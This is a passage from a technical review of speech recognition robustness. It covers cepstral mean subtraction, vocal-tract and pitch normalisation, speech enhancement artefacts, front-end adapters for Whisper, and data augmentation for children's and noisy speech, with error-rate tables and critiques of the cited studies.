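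The subtraction also removes $\bar s(b)$, the average of the speech. Over several minutes this average mostly reflects the speaker, but over a single word it reflects the word. If someone says only a steady "ah", the average is the vowel, and subtraction leaves zero in every band. The same happens with a steady "ee", so the two vowels can't be told apart after subtraction.

Westphal, in *The Use of Cepstral Means in Conversational Speech Recognition*, compared two ways of subtracting the cepstral mean with a 1990s recogniser. On Switchboard calls, the word error rate was 39.8% when the recogniser subtracted each utterance's own mean and 38.3% when it subtracted the speaker's mean over the whole conversation. On a second set of calls, the difference was only 0.1 points.

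In speaker verification, the speaker's average spectrum helps identify them, so subtracting the whole average may remove too much. *Parameterized Channel Normalization for Far-field Deep Speaker Verification* (2021) describes a version in which training determines how much of the average to subtract in each frequency band, from none to all of it.

#### Noise, pauses and echoes

Mean subtraction works only if the filter adds its constant to every frame. If hiss enters after the filter, for instance on a telephone line, the filter has no effect on the pauses. When pauses make up a share $q$ of the recording, the average contains only $(1-q)\,c_b$, and $q\,c_b$ remains in the speech. For a microphone that weakens a band by 10 decibels, 2 decibels of the error remain if pauses make up a fifth of the recording, and 6 decibels if they make up three fifths. The level of the hiss also enters the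 average, so the correction depends on how long the speaker paused.

Westphal tried to avoid this by averaging only over frames that contained speech. On recordings from a microphone on a table, the WER fell from 49.2% to 42.5%. On headset recordings like those in the training set, it hardly changed (15.1% before and 15.2% after). Subtracting separate averages from speech and pauses slightly raised the WER on telephone calls. Westphal attributes this rise to speech and pauses then both averaging zero, which makes them harder to tell apart.

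Noise that overlaps the speech is harder to remove because it affects weak bands far more than strong ones, so no single constant can correct both. *Multivariate-Gaussian-Based Cepstral Normalization* gives a formula for a noisy, filtered band in which the noise term depends on the clean speech that the software is trying to recover.

Mean subtraction can't remove long echoes either. In a room with an RT60 of 0.4 seconds, an echo takes 16 times the length of a 25-millisecond frame to decay by 60 decibels. Each frame therefore contains the current sound plus echoes of earlier ones, and the logarithm of that sum doesn't separate into speech plus a constant. Wang, Nakagawa and Kitaoka (2008) combine the usual subtraction with one calculated over a longer window. They assume that a sound such as a vowel stays steady for that long, which short consonants don't.

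Mismatch can remain after mean subtraction. Yu and colleagues subtracted each utterance's mean from the features they gave their networks for Aurora 4, the corpus of read newspaper text. The network trained on varied recordings still had a WER of about 9% when only the microphone changed, compared with 5.6% on clean speech from the main microphone.

### Warping the frequency axis

A shorter vocal tract moves formants to higher frequencies. Mean subtraction can't undo this, because it changes the height of the spectrum in each band and not the positions of the peaks. Vocal-tract length normalisation (VTLN) stretches or squeezes the frequency axis instead. Software tries a range of warp factors $\alpha$ and keeps the one under which the recogniser's acoustic model finds the speech most probable:

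$$\hat\alpha=\arg\max_\alpha\ \log p\big(X^{\alpha}\mid W\big)$$

Here $X^{\alpha}$ is the recording after warping, and $W$ is a transcript, usually from the recogniser's first pass. Engineers normalise the training recordings in the same way, so the model learns from voices with roughly the same effective vocal tract length.

A single vowel may not be enough to choose the factor. The vowel in the earlier example, with its first two formants at 730 and 1,075 Hz, fits an average man's "ah" without warping and his "aw" with a factor of 1.28. A longer recording helps because one factor has to suit all its vowels. But if the first transcript is badly wrong, the search may pick a factor that fits the wrong words.

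Yu and colleagues report how much VTLN helped three kinds of acoustic model on Switchboard.

| Acoustic model | WER without VTLN (%) | WER with VTLN (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6 | 21.5 | 9% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 24.2 | 22.5 | 7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 17.1 | 16.8 | 2% |

A Gaussian mixture model describes each speech sound with a set of bell curves over the input features. If the training speakers have vocal tracts of different lengths, the curves for "aw" have to spread until they overlap those for "ah", and warping narrows the curves again. Yu and colleagues conclude that the deep network had largely learned to ignore these speaker differences on its own. A second adaptation method, which fits a linear transform to each speaker's features, also lost much of its benefit, with further gains of 5%, 4% and 2%.

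This explanation is convincing for speakers like those in the training set, but the experiment doesn't isolate depth, because the seven-layer network also had far more parameters than the single-layer one. Yu and colleagues trained a single-layer network of similar total size, which had a WER of 22.6%, but they give no VTLN result for it. The test calls also closely resembled the training calls. A network can only learn to ignore differences that its training speakers show, so a small gain from VTLN for adults on the telephone doesn't imply a small gain for a four-year-old.

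### Using pitch to normalise children's speech

Yeung, Fan and Alwan (2021), in *Fundamental Frequency Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation for Child Speech Recognition*, replace the search for a warp factor with a measurement of pitch. They take the median f0 of an utterance and shift the whole spectrum along the mel scale until that f0 reaches a default value:

$$f_{\text{norm}}=f_{\text{orig}}-\big(f_{0,\text{utt}}-f_{0,\text{default}}\big)\quad\text{(all in mels)}$$

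With their default of 100 Hz, the same rule in hertz is

$$f_{\text{norm}}=(700+f_{\text{orig}})\,\frac{800}{700+f_{0,\text{utt}}}-700$$

In one example, the rule lowers a seven-year-old boy's f0 from 270 Hz to 100 Hz, a formant from 1,000 Hz to 702 Hz, and another from 3,000 Hz to 2,352 Hz. The formants move proportionally much less than the pitch, which is closer to the real difference between children and men than multiplying every frequency by one factor.

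The shift leaves wide gaps between a child's harmonics. The boy's first three harmonics move from 270, 540 and 810 Hz to 100, 323 and 545 Hz. They are still over 220 Hz apart, so they trace the formants only coarsely.

The method also assumes that pitch predicts formants, but a speaker's pitch can change without changing the formants. If an excited man raises his f0 from 115 to 200 Hz and keeps his mouth in the same position for "aw", his first formant stays at 570 Hz, but the normalised formant falls from 547 to 429 Hz. Whispered speech has no f0 for the method to use.

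Yeung and colleagues trained a network on 960 hours of audiobooks read by adults, then on children's speech, and tested it on two collections of recordings of children reading sentences.

| Training and features | WER on OGI Kids' (%) | WER on CMU Kids (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult speech only | 59.70 | 37.49 |
| Adult speech, then children's | 6.84 | 16.88 |
| The same, with f0 normalisation | 6.50 | 16.93 |

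The improvement on OGI Kids' was not statistically significant, and there was none on CMU Kids. Normalisation had little to correct after the network was trained on children's speech. It would probably help more when no children's speech is available for training, but Yeung and colleagues don't report results for the adult-only network with and without it. They suggest that the method works better when speakers' ages vary widely, and ages vary more in OGI Kids' than in CMU Kids.

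Liu, Li and Lee (2022), in *An Investigation on Applying Acoustic Feature Conversion to ASR*, tested Mandarin recognition of children's speech without transcribed children's speech for training. They trained recognisers on 60 hours of adult speech, converted in five ways to resemble children's speech. Shifting f0 and formants by the same rule, with a default of 270 Hz, gave the best result, but reduced the WER on children's read speech only from 29.0% to 28.3%. The recogniser trained on unconverted speech had a WER of 8.9% on adults, so most of the gap between children and adults remained.

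Two of the other conversions matched the average and spread of the adult features to those of the children. Both raised the WER to 30.3%, although the average spectra then matched almost perfectly. This illustrates Kouw and Loog's warning that aligning the inputs of two domains does not necessarily align the relation between sound and text. A neural network that translated adult features into child-like ones gave the highest WER, 31.7%, even though a separate classifier labelled all its output as children's speech.

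### Why cleaner speech can be harder to recognise

Speech enhancement is meant to remove added noise or echoes. A typical enhancer calculates a spectrogram, multiplies each point by a number that a neural network computes to suppress noise, and converts the result back into sound. Droppo and Acero warned in their chapter that enhancement designed for listeners doesn't always help recognisers, because people and machines tolerate different distortions.

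Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested this on 500 mock medical consultations. They added hospital noise, short bursts or white noise, then transcribed the recordings with and without a widely used enhancer, MetricGAN+. The table shows the results for hospital noise 10 decibels weaker than the speech. The error rate is a version of WER that ignores differences such as "5mg" versus "five milligrams".

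| Recogniser | Noisy speech (%) | After enhancement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 |
| Parakeet TDT 1.1B | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 | 9.2 |

Enhancement raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and recording condition. The processing itself must have done the harm, because enhancement raised Whisper's error rate from 6.5% to 9.8% even when there was almost no noise to remove. In that condition, the hospital noise was 50 decibels weaker than the speech, with about a three-hundredth of its amplitude. Chondhekar and colleagues suggest that modern recognisers are robust enough to do without enhancement, but that would explain only why it didn't help, not why it increased errors. Whisper was also not fully robust, since strong white noise raised its error rate by 9.7 points.

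The company behind the study also built Parrotlet-a, but this hardly affects the main finding because enhancement hurt all four recognisers. A more important limitation is that the study covers only one enhancer.

#### Separating artefacts from leftover noise

*How Bad Are Artifacts?* (2022) introduced a way to find out which part of an enhancer's error does the harm. Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, extended it. For a recording with one speaker, they split the enhanced signal into three parts:

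$$\hat s=s_{\text{target}}+e_{\text{noise}}+e_{\text{artefact}}$$

Ochiai and colleagues split the processed signal into three parts. The first is whatever a fixed filter could produce from the clean speech. The second is the remaining noise. The third, the artefact, is everything that no combination of filtered speech and filtered noise could produce. They then made the remaining noise and the artefact louder or quieter separately and transcribed the result. Reducing the artefact lowered the WER greatly, while reducing the remaining noise had relatively little effect.

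This suggests a simple remedy, which is to mix some of the noisy recording $y$ back in:

$$\hat s_{\text{mix}}=(1-\omega)\,\hat s+\omega\,y$$

Mixing in the noisy recording, which contains no artefacts, reduces the artefacts but brings back some noise. The table shows the effect on recordings of newspaper text read aloud, with noise as loud as the speech. Higher scores are better on PESQ, an automatic measure of quality.

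| Input to the recogniser | Speech above remaining noise (dB) | PESQ | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 0.2 | 1.21 | 15.9 |
| Enhanced recording | 17.7 | 2.00 | 16.6 |
| Enhanced, with 40% noisy recording | 6.8 | 1.53 | 13.0 |

The enhanced recording has the best sound quality but the highest WER. On real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, the WER was 28.7% without enhancement, 31.7% with it and 22.5% after mixing. Training the enhancer to penalise artefacts more heavily than noise worked about as well, with a WER of 22.3%.

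The term "artefact" covers two kinds of damage. The first is information loss, as when an enhancer removes a faint "f" together with the noise around it. The missing consonant counts as an artefact because a fixed filter can't delete one sound and leave the rest. Enhancers can also add strange sounds, which may only be unfamiliar to the recogniser, in which case the damage is mismatch.

Retraining the recogniser helps to distinguish the two. Ochiai and colleagues first trained their recogniser on noisy speech. When they trained it on enhanced speech instead, its WER on enhanced speech fell from 16.6% to 12.9%, below the original recogniser's 15.9% on noisy speech. With a weaker enhancer, the same change reduced the WER from 26.3% to 15.0%. Most of the harm therefore came from unfamiliar sound, at least for this older type of recogniser. But the recogniser trained only on enhanced speech had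 a WER of 30.5% on noisy speech, so the enhancer would have to stay on whenever it was used.

Enhancement can also help without retraining. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* cites an earlier denoiser that reduced WER by more than 30% relative on CHiME-4, a noisy speech benchmark. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found that enhancement helped Whisper recognise speech from people with weak or hard-to-control speech muscles. Enhancement generally gave no further benefit after Whisper was fine-tuned on such speech.

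### Training the front end to help the recogniser

If enhancers fail because they aim for pleasant sound, an obvious remedy is to train them for accurate transcripts. Dissen, Yonash and colleagues (2025), in *A Front-End Adaptation Network for Improving Speech Recognition Performance in Packet Loss*, placed a small network in front of Whisper. It takes in the damaged mel spectrogram $\tilde X$ and outputs a corrected one, $f_\theta(\tilde X)$. Whisper's own weights stay fixed, but its transcription error determines how the small network changes during training:

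$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\,L_{\text{ASR}}\big(g(f_\theta(\tilde X)),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\big\|X-f_\theta(\tilde X)\big\|_1$$

Here $g$ is Whisper, $y$ is the correct transcript and $X$ is the clean spectrogram. The second term keeps the output close to clean speech. Dissen and colleagues gave it about a fiftieth of the weight of the first, but training sometimes became unstable without it.

The network was trained on LibriSpeech recordings with added noise, echoes and packet loss, which leaves gaps where parts of an internet call failed to arrive. It was tested on native Mandarin speakers talking in English. With random noise and echoes and 20% packet loss, the word error rate fell from 66% to 42%, which is still a poor transcript. The network also scored very low on PESQ, a measure of perceived speech quality, which suggests that sound quality is the wrong target for improving recognition.

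The network consistently reduced errors in white noise but hardly helped in pub noise, perhaps because babble resembles speech and keeps changing. Demucs, a conventional enhancer, made recognition worse in white noise, pub noise and echoes. The best system in echoes was a diffusion model trained specifically to remove reverberation. Like Demucs, it was trained to produce clean sound, so a front end can help recognition without being trained through the recogniser.

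Using the front end preserves more of Whisper's other abilities than retraining Whisper does. When Dissen and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on the same damaged audiobooks, it became much worse on undamaged speech from other English speakers and on Spanish. The front end caused only a slight loss on undamaged speech and reduced errors under packet loss in every language tested. Most of the experiments used Whisper base, a small model. Whisper large-v2 degraded seriously only when more than 20% of the frames were missing, so a front end has less to correct at ordinary loss rates.

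The method can introduce errors when gaps are long. Dissen and colleagues removed between one and ten consecutive speech sounds from each recording. The front end reduced deleted words by about 10 percentage points, but for gaps longer than about four sounds it increased substitutions, and insertions rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 2% for Whisper alone. Some of the new words suited the sentence but were not what the speaker had said, because the network had lost the sounds that identified the original words and could only fill the gap with likely speech.

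### Filling in missing frequencies

Bandwidth extension faces the same limit in frequency instead of time. It generates a plausible upper half of the spectrum for telephone speech, which stops at 4,000 Hz, so that a recogniser trained on full-band recordings receives input similar to its training data.

In the "seat" and "feet" example, a full-band recogniser gets 60% of the filtered recordings wrong. If the extension software always adds the strong hiss of an "s", the recogniser writes "seat" every time and its error rate falls to 40%, the lowest possible. If the software instead adds an "s" to a random 60% of the recordings and an "f" to the rest, the two words occur in realistic proportions, but 48% of the transcripts are wrong. More realistic output can therefore be less accurate. In both cases, the software gives the recogniser clear evidence of a sound that the recording never contained.

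How much bandwidth extension can help depends on the recogniser. In Yu and colleagues' bandwidth experiment, nearly all the added errors came from mismatch, and a good extension method might remove many of them without retraining. Current recognisers often have little mismatch to remove. G.711 telephone coding hardly affected six of the seven systems in Tay and colleagues' tests on read English, so artefacts from an extension method could easily cause more errors than the missing frequencies do.

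### An adapter trained on parallel recordings

Huang and colleagues correct the vectors inside the recogniser rather than repairing the sound, partly because of the evidence on enhancement artefacts. Their method requires parallel recordings, like those from the eight microphones in their Hakka corpus.

They made two copies of the encoder from a small Whisper model. The first, the teacher, stays as it was and receives the recording from the condenser microphone, which gave the fewest errors. The second has small trainable layers, called adapters, inserted into each block, and receives the same utterance from one of seven microphones. Training changes only the adapters, to bring the outputs of the two copies together:

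$$L=\big\|\text{Enc}_{\text{adapted}}(x_{\text{mic}})-\text{Enc}_{\text{original}}(x_{\text{condenser}})\big\|^2$$

Because both recordings contain the same words from the same speaker, the difference between them comes almost entirely from the channel. The adapters need no transcripts or microphone labels. The seven microphones include the condenser, so the encoder also learns to leave good recordings unchanged.

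Huang and colleagues left the webcam out of this training to test whether the correction works on a new device. The table shows character error rates with a decoder tuned on the other seven microphones.

| Encoder and decoder | Webcam (%) | Condenser (%) | Average of all eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 2.48 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Adapted encoder, same decoder | 2.17 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Adapted encoder, decoder retuned | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

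The first step, from 2.48% to 2.17%, is the clearest evidence because only the encoder changed. Retuning the decoder helps further because the adapted vectors don't exactly match those it was trained on.

Some of the second gain may have come from something other than removing the channel. Retuning also reduced the error on condenser recordings by 13%, although these were already the target of the normalisation. The decoder may learn better when all its training vectors are similar, or the extra tuning may have helped on its own. Huang and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely because the original decoders had already converged, but they don't report results for an original decoder with the same extra training. The error on webcam recordings fell by 31%, so extra tuning probably doesn't explain the whole improvement there.

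The benefit was much smaller on a Taiwanese corpus, which differs in language and was probably recorded with different devices. With a decoder trained on several microphones, the adapted encoder reduced the average character error rate only from 9.51% to 9.32%. In a separate test with a decoder trained on one microphone, retuning reduced the rate from 9.92% to 9.42%. Much of what the adapters learned may therefore be specific to the original microphones or to Hakka.

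SPLICE, an older method included in Droppo and Acero's chapter, also learned from paired recordings, mapping noisy features to clean ones. The data is still the obstacle, because few teams could collect a corpus like Huang and colleagues' for every device their customers own. Passing clean recordings through simulated microphones would produce pairs more easily, but the adapters would then learn to undo the simulation, so they would help with real devices only as much as the simulation resembles those devices.

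## Training on transformed speech

Correcting a recording before recognition means estimating what happened to it, every time. Data augmentation does the work once, during training. A team alters copies of its training recordings, keeps their transcripts, and trains the recogniser on both versions. If software draws each transformation $T$ from a distribution $Q$, and $a$ is the share of altered recordings, training minimises

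$$(1-a)\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]+a\,\mathbb E_{T\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(T(x)),y)\big]$$

Augmentation should remove most of the mismatch if the original transcript is still correct for the altered audio, the transformations in $Q$ cover the changes that occur at inference time, and the model can fit altered and unaltered speech together. Training on mixed bandwidths did this for Yu and colleagues, but each of these conditions sometimes fails.

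### Hiding parts of the spectrogram

SpecAugment, a standard part of many training recipes, is the transformation that most challenges the assumption that the transcript stays valid, because it removes part of the signal. Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, blank out a random block of up to 27 neighbouring mel bands out of 80 and another of up to 100 successive frames, and stretch the time axis slightly. On LibriSpeech's "other" part, the same network had a WER of 13.4% without masks, 10.0% with one mask of each kind and 9.2% with two of each. Removing either kind of mask raised WER by about one percentage point, while removing the stretching raised it by 0.1.

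A hundred frames last one second, so the longest mask hides half of the two-second kitchen sentence. If the mask covers "kitchen light off", the transcript still contains words that are missing from the audio. For telephone speech, Park and colleagues limited each time mask to a fifth of the recording. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) scales the masking to the recording's length.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation*, argue that masking mainly teaches a model to guess missing words and does little to prepare it for unfamiliar voices. Their results only partly support this. When they trained a small Whisper-type model on LibriSpeech, masking with SpecAugment cut the WER on one set of children's speech from 77.3% to 65.0%, close to the 63.1% achieved by their own method, which alters pitch,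 loudness and vowels. On a second set, SpecAugment raised the WER from 90.4% to 92.3%, while their method lowered it to 82.4%. If masking does train guessing, it might also encourage hallucinations, but neither study counts them.

### Simulated speeds, rooms and whispers

Speed perturbation is a simpler method that changes pitch, formants and duration together. In *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015) resample every recording to 0.9 and 1.1 times its speed and train on both copies and the original. This reduced the word error rate on telephone conversations from 20.7% to 19.3%. With a shorter training run, the error rate was 19.7% with speed perturbation, 19.9% with warping of only the frequency axis (vocal tract length perturbation, or VTLP), and 20.3% with changes only to tempo.

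Speed perturbation covers a narrow range. It shifts the average man's pitch from 115 Hz to 104 or 127 Hz, about half a standard deviation, which is still far from the average woman's 199 Hz. It therefore mostly adds voices similar to those already in the corpus. The relative gain was 2% to 4% on three other corpora, but the error rate barely changed (30.8% to 30.7%) on a 5,500-hour corpus that already contained simulated echoes. Ko and colleagues suggest that the echoes had supplied enough variation, but the corpus was also by far the largest, and its size may explain the small gain.

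Multi-condition training mixes clean speech with speech from many simulated or real settings. For distant microphones, Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, computed

$$x_r[t]=x[t]*h_s[t]+\sum_i n_i[t]*h_i[t]+d[t]$$

$x$ is the clean speech and $h_s$ is the room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a single click would leave. Convolution, written $*$, adds those echoes to the speech. Each noise $n_i$ comes from its own point in the room and has its own impulse response $h_i$, and $d$ is general background noise. The medium-sized rooms were 10 to 30 metres long and wide and 2 to 5 metres high, with absorption coefficients from 0.2 to 0.8. Signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 0 to 20 dB.

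| Training speech | WER on distant speech (%) | WER on telephone speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean telephone speech | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| Simulated rooms only | 39.3 | 16.4 |
| Clean and simulated rooms | 40.4 | 14.9 |
| Clean and real rooms | 38.6 | 14.9 |
| Clean and simulated rooms, with point noises | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Clean and real rooms, with point noises | 34.7 | 15.1 |

Training only on echoing speech made results on ordinary calls a point worse, and adding the clean recordings back removed that loss. The simulation also didn't have to be very accurate. Its echoes lacked the rich late part of real ones, but the difference in results nearly disappeared once both versions included noise. Augmentation helped less where real distant recordings were already available for training. On meetings recorded with one distant microphone, adding simulated copies of headset speech lowered the WER from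 45.2% to 42.6%.

Codecs fit the same recipe, with software encoding and decoding part of the training speech, as in Zolkepli's experiment with simulated telephone channels.

A simulation of whispering can be useful even if it misses much of the real change. *Improving Whispered Speech Recognition Performance using Pseudo-whispered based Data Augmentation* (2023), the published version of Lin's similarly titled thesis (2023), simulates whispering by removing the contribution of the vocal folds, then widening and raising the formants. A recogniser trained on ordinary speech had a WER of 51.2% on ordinary speech, 56.5% when only the formants were changed, 78.0% when only the voicing was removed, 79.7% with both changes and 101.9% on real whispers. Missing voicing therefore accounts for most of the simulated increase, but the full simulation reproduces only a little over half of the real increase.

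Simulated whispers still helped in training. Lin's best baseline was already trained on 26 hours of real whispers, and adding simulated whispers made from three hours of another corpus, TIMIT, cut its WER on real whispers from 44.4% to 36.3%. Its WER on ordinary speech also fell, from 37.9% to 33.4%, so some of the gain is probably unrelated to whispering. The whispered corpus takes its sentences from TIMIT, so the extra copies of those sentences may have taught the model their wording.

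### Fitting old and new sound together

Adding real whispers to one of Lin's smaller training sets cut the word error rate on whispers from 101.9% to 63.5% but raised it on ordinary speech from 51.2% to 56.3%. Because the whispers were real, unrealistic simulation can't explain the higher error rate on ordinary speech.

A larger model and longer training can help. Park and colleagues found that with SpecAugment their networks underfitted instead of overfitting, and no longer fitted even the unaltered training recordings well. A larger network and twice as many training steps lowered the WER on LibriSpeech "other" by 0.5 points without masks (13.4% to 12.9%) and by 1.5 points with them (9.2% to 7.7%). Their longest training run took about 24 days.

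Increasing a model's capacity does not help when the same input has one correct label if the speech was altered and another if it was not, as with the scaled "aw" and the "ah" in the earlier two-formant example.

### Making more women's voices

In *No Pitch Left Behind*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) changed f0 and formants separately to compensate for the gender imbalance in a corpus of TED talks, where men speak 70% of the segments. Their software draws a new median f0 from a normal distribution with a mean of 250 Hz for a female voice and 140 Hz for a male one. It multiplies the formants by 1.2 or 0.8 only when the target gender differs from the speaker's. The "Random" policy alters half the recordings and picks the target gender at random. The "Opposite" policy always switches gender.

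| Training | Women, main test (%) | Men, main test (%) | Women, second test (%) | Men, second test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 8.51 | 10.79 | 8.72 | 6.59 |
| VTLP | 8.61 | 11.03 | 9.04 | 7.61 |
| Random | 7.67 | 10.50 | 8.10 | 6.62 |
| Opposite | 7.70 | 10.59 | 8.40 | 7.02 |

All four models also used SpecAugment. VTLP, which had helped on telephone speech, raised the WER for both genders on both tests. Without the formant changes, the Random policy's WER for women on the main test rose from 7.67% to 7.98%. When f0 also stayed within each speaker's own gender range, the WER was 8.46%, hardly better than with no pitch changes. Small variations around existing voices helped little here, and the largest gains came at pitches that were rare in the corpus.

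Fucci and colleagues conclude from Random beating Opposite that variety matters more than balance. They take Opposite to have equal numbers of male and female voices, but their settings made 70% of the voices female. Men made 70% of the original recordings, and Opposite turned 70% of the men's recordings into female voices and 30% of the women's into male ones, so the female share became $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.7=70\%$. This replaced a male majority with an equally large female one, which may be why errors on men rose in the second test. Switching half of each group would have balanced the corpus, and on their development recordings that setting did slightly worse than either chosen policy (11.3% against 10.9%). The conclusion may therefore be right, but comparing Random with Opposite doesn't establish it.

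### Imitation children and real ones

Children's formants don't all differ from adults' by the same factor. Singh, Sailor and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Modification Based Data Augmentation for Improving End-to-End ASR for Children's Speech*, therefore warped four regions of the adult spectrum separately, raising the lowest by 18% to 67% and the highest by at most 18%. They also varied the energy of each region. With 100 hours of adult audiobooks for training, combining this method with VTLP reduced the WER on children's speech from 36.1% to 32.2%. Adding 50 hours of real children's speech to the unmodified adult speech reduced it to 7.7%.

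*Improving child speech recognition with augmented child-like speech* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared pitch shifting for Dutch with voice conversion, in which a network re-creates a recording in another person's voice. With no child speech for training, raising teenagers' pitch by 250 to 370 cents lowered the WER from 32.7% to 26.0%, while converting the teenagers' speech to German children's voices lowered it only to 30.8%. Conversion worked better once seven hours of Dutch children's speech were available. Adding pitch-shifted copies of that speech lowered the WER from 12.3% to 10.8%, while adding copies in German children's voices lowered it to 9.1%. Conversion seems to work best when the original speaker is a child, because it can keep the child's pronunciation and hesitations. However, the test set had only six children.

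Newer systems can clone a child's voice from a few seconds of speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 80 children from one clip each, generated 16,000 sentences in those voices, and fine-tuned Whisper-small on them. The table compares the three studies. The last column shows the improvement from imitated speech alone as a share of the improvement from real children's speech.

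| Study | No child speech (%) | Imitation child speech (%) | Real child speech (%) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 36.1 | 32.2 | 7.7 | 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32.7 | 26.0 | 12.3 | 33% |
| Goodarzi and colleagues | 19.8 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 31% |

Real speech works much better even in small amounts, 7 hours in the Dutch study and 9.5 in the cloning study. This is partly because it came from the same collections as the test speech, with similar wording and recording conditions. Goodarzi and colleagues show how much wording can matter. Fine-tuning on voices from a different children's corpus, reading text like that in the test speech, gave a WER of 17.7%. Using voices from the test speech's corpus with the other corpus's text gave 24.5%, which was worse than no fine-tuning.

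The gains were also largest on the kind of simulated speech used for training. Fine-tuning on cloned speech cut the WER on other cloned voices from 7.7% to 2.1%, but on real children only from 19.8% to 16.4%. Testing only on synthetic speech would therefore have overstated the improvement for real children. One likely reason for the gap is that Goodarzi and colleagues removed fillers such as "um" from the text before generating the speech.

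Results are similar for keyword spotting. *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* (2025) altered adult speech with separate factors for pitch (1.2), speaking rate (0.8) and formants (−0.05). This improved on the baseline, but choosing features from particular layers of a pretrained model helped more.

### What augmentation adds to a pretrained model

The training data of large pretrained recognisers already covers a wide range of voices, so augmentation adds less. In *Selective Attention Merging for low resource tasks*, Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper-small on MyST, a corpus of children talking to a virtual science tutor. Whisper-small's WER was 13.44% before fine-tuning.

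| Added to the real recordings | WER with 1 hour (%) | WER with 10 hours (%) | WER with 133 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.64 | 9.94 | 9.34 |
| Pitch shifts of 1 to 12 semitones | 10.21 | 9.62 | 8.84 |
| Speeds of 0.9 and 1.1 | 10.04 | 10.38 | 8.89 |
| VTLP, factors 0.9 and 1.1 | 9.91 | 9.18 | 8.95 |
| SpecAugment | 9.77 | 9.25 | 9.03 |
| Synthetic speech | 9.13 | 9.30 | 8.89 |

With the full corpus, every method gained 0.3 to 0.5 points. Pitch shifts gained the most, although the largest upward shift would raise a ten-year-old's voice from 270 to 540 Hz, far above an ordinary child's speaking voice. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from preventing overfitting, which doesn't require realistic voices. Differences of a few tenths may also be due to chance. One hour of real speech plus synthetic speech supposedly beats 133 hours of real speech alone, and adding nine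 more real hours makes the result worse.

Adding synthetic speech in many voices may help more than changing the speed of existing recordings. *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) starts with 100 hours of real speech that switches between languages. Whisper-small had an error rate of 13.4% with speed perturbation and 12.6% with 300 hours of synthetic speech in hundreds of voices. The paper attributes the improvement to the variety of speakers, but the amount of added speech also differed, since three-speed perturbation adds only about 200 hours of copies.

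### More hours or more variety

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* explains that the original Whisper models were trained on 680,000 hours of audio without augmentation, because such a large collection from the internet already covered many speakers, rooms and devices. The paper contrasts them with models trained on LibriSpeech, which match a human listener on LibriSpeech but make about twice as many errors as a human on other datasets. OpenAI still added SpecAugment when it trained the second large model for 2.5 times as many passes over the data.

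Even a very large training corpus can lack some kinds of speech. Whisper-small had a WER of 43.3% on Zhang and colleagues' recordings of Dutch children reading aloud, and 6.8% after fine-tuning on a few hours of children's speech and converted copies. In Shah and colleagues' benchmark, more training hours also brought little benefit once model size was taken into account, though the models differed in other ways. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.25 to 9 billion parameters, all trained on the same 180,000 hours. Errors on children's speech fell as model size increased to about one billion parameters, then levelled off or rose.

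Augmenting a small corpus recovers some of what scale provides. Liu and colleagues trained the Whisper-base design from scratch on LibriSpeech's 960 hours.

| Training | LibriSpeech "other" (%) | Children, MyST (%) | Accented adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 hours, no augmentation | 29.0 | 77.3 | 56.6 |
| 960 hours, augmented, longest training | 21.8 | 58.0 | 40.3 |
| OpenAI's 680,000 hours | 13.0 | 31.7 | 22.0 |

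The augmented model closes 42% of the gap on children and 47% on accented adults, partly because it was trained for three times as long. It still gets more than half the children's words wrong.

Liu and colleagues conclude that variety in sound matters more than variety in text. Their main evidence is a model trained on a huge range of sentences read by one synthetic voice. The model transcribed that voice almost perfectly but had a WER above 100% on human speakers. This shows that a model needs some variety in sound, but a single voice is too extreme a case to show which kind of variety matters more in an ordinary corpus.

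Goodarzi and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of speaker variety and data volume. With 16,000 synthetic sentences in every run, going from 5 to 40 cloned speakers lowered the WER on a different children's corpus from 22.6% to 20.8%, and 80 speakers gave 21.3%. With 80 speakers in every run, going from 25 to 200 sentences per speaker lowered it only from 22.5% to 22.1%. These results favour adding speakers over adding sentences, but all the voices came from one synthesiser and one set of children.

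The mix of training data also matters. Ying and colleagues repeated recordings of the youngest children four times and of the oldest twice, a crude form of importance weighting. The WER on CMU Kids fell from 16.4% to 14.0% without new recordings.

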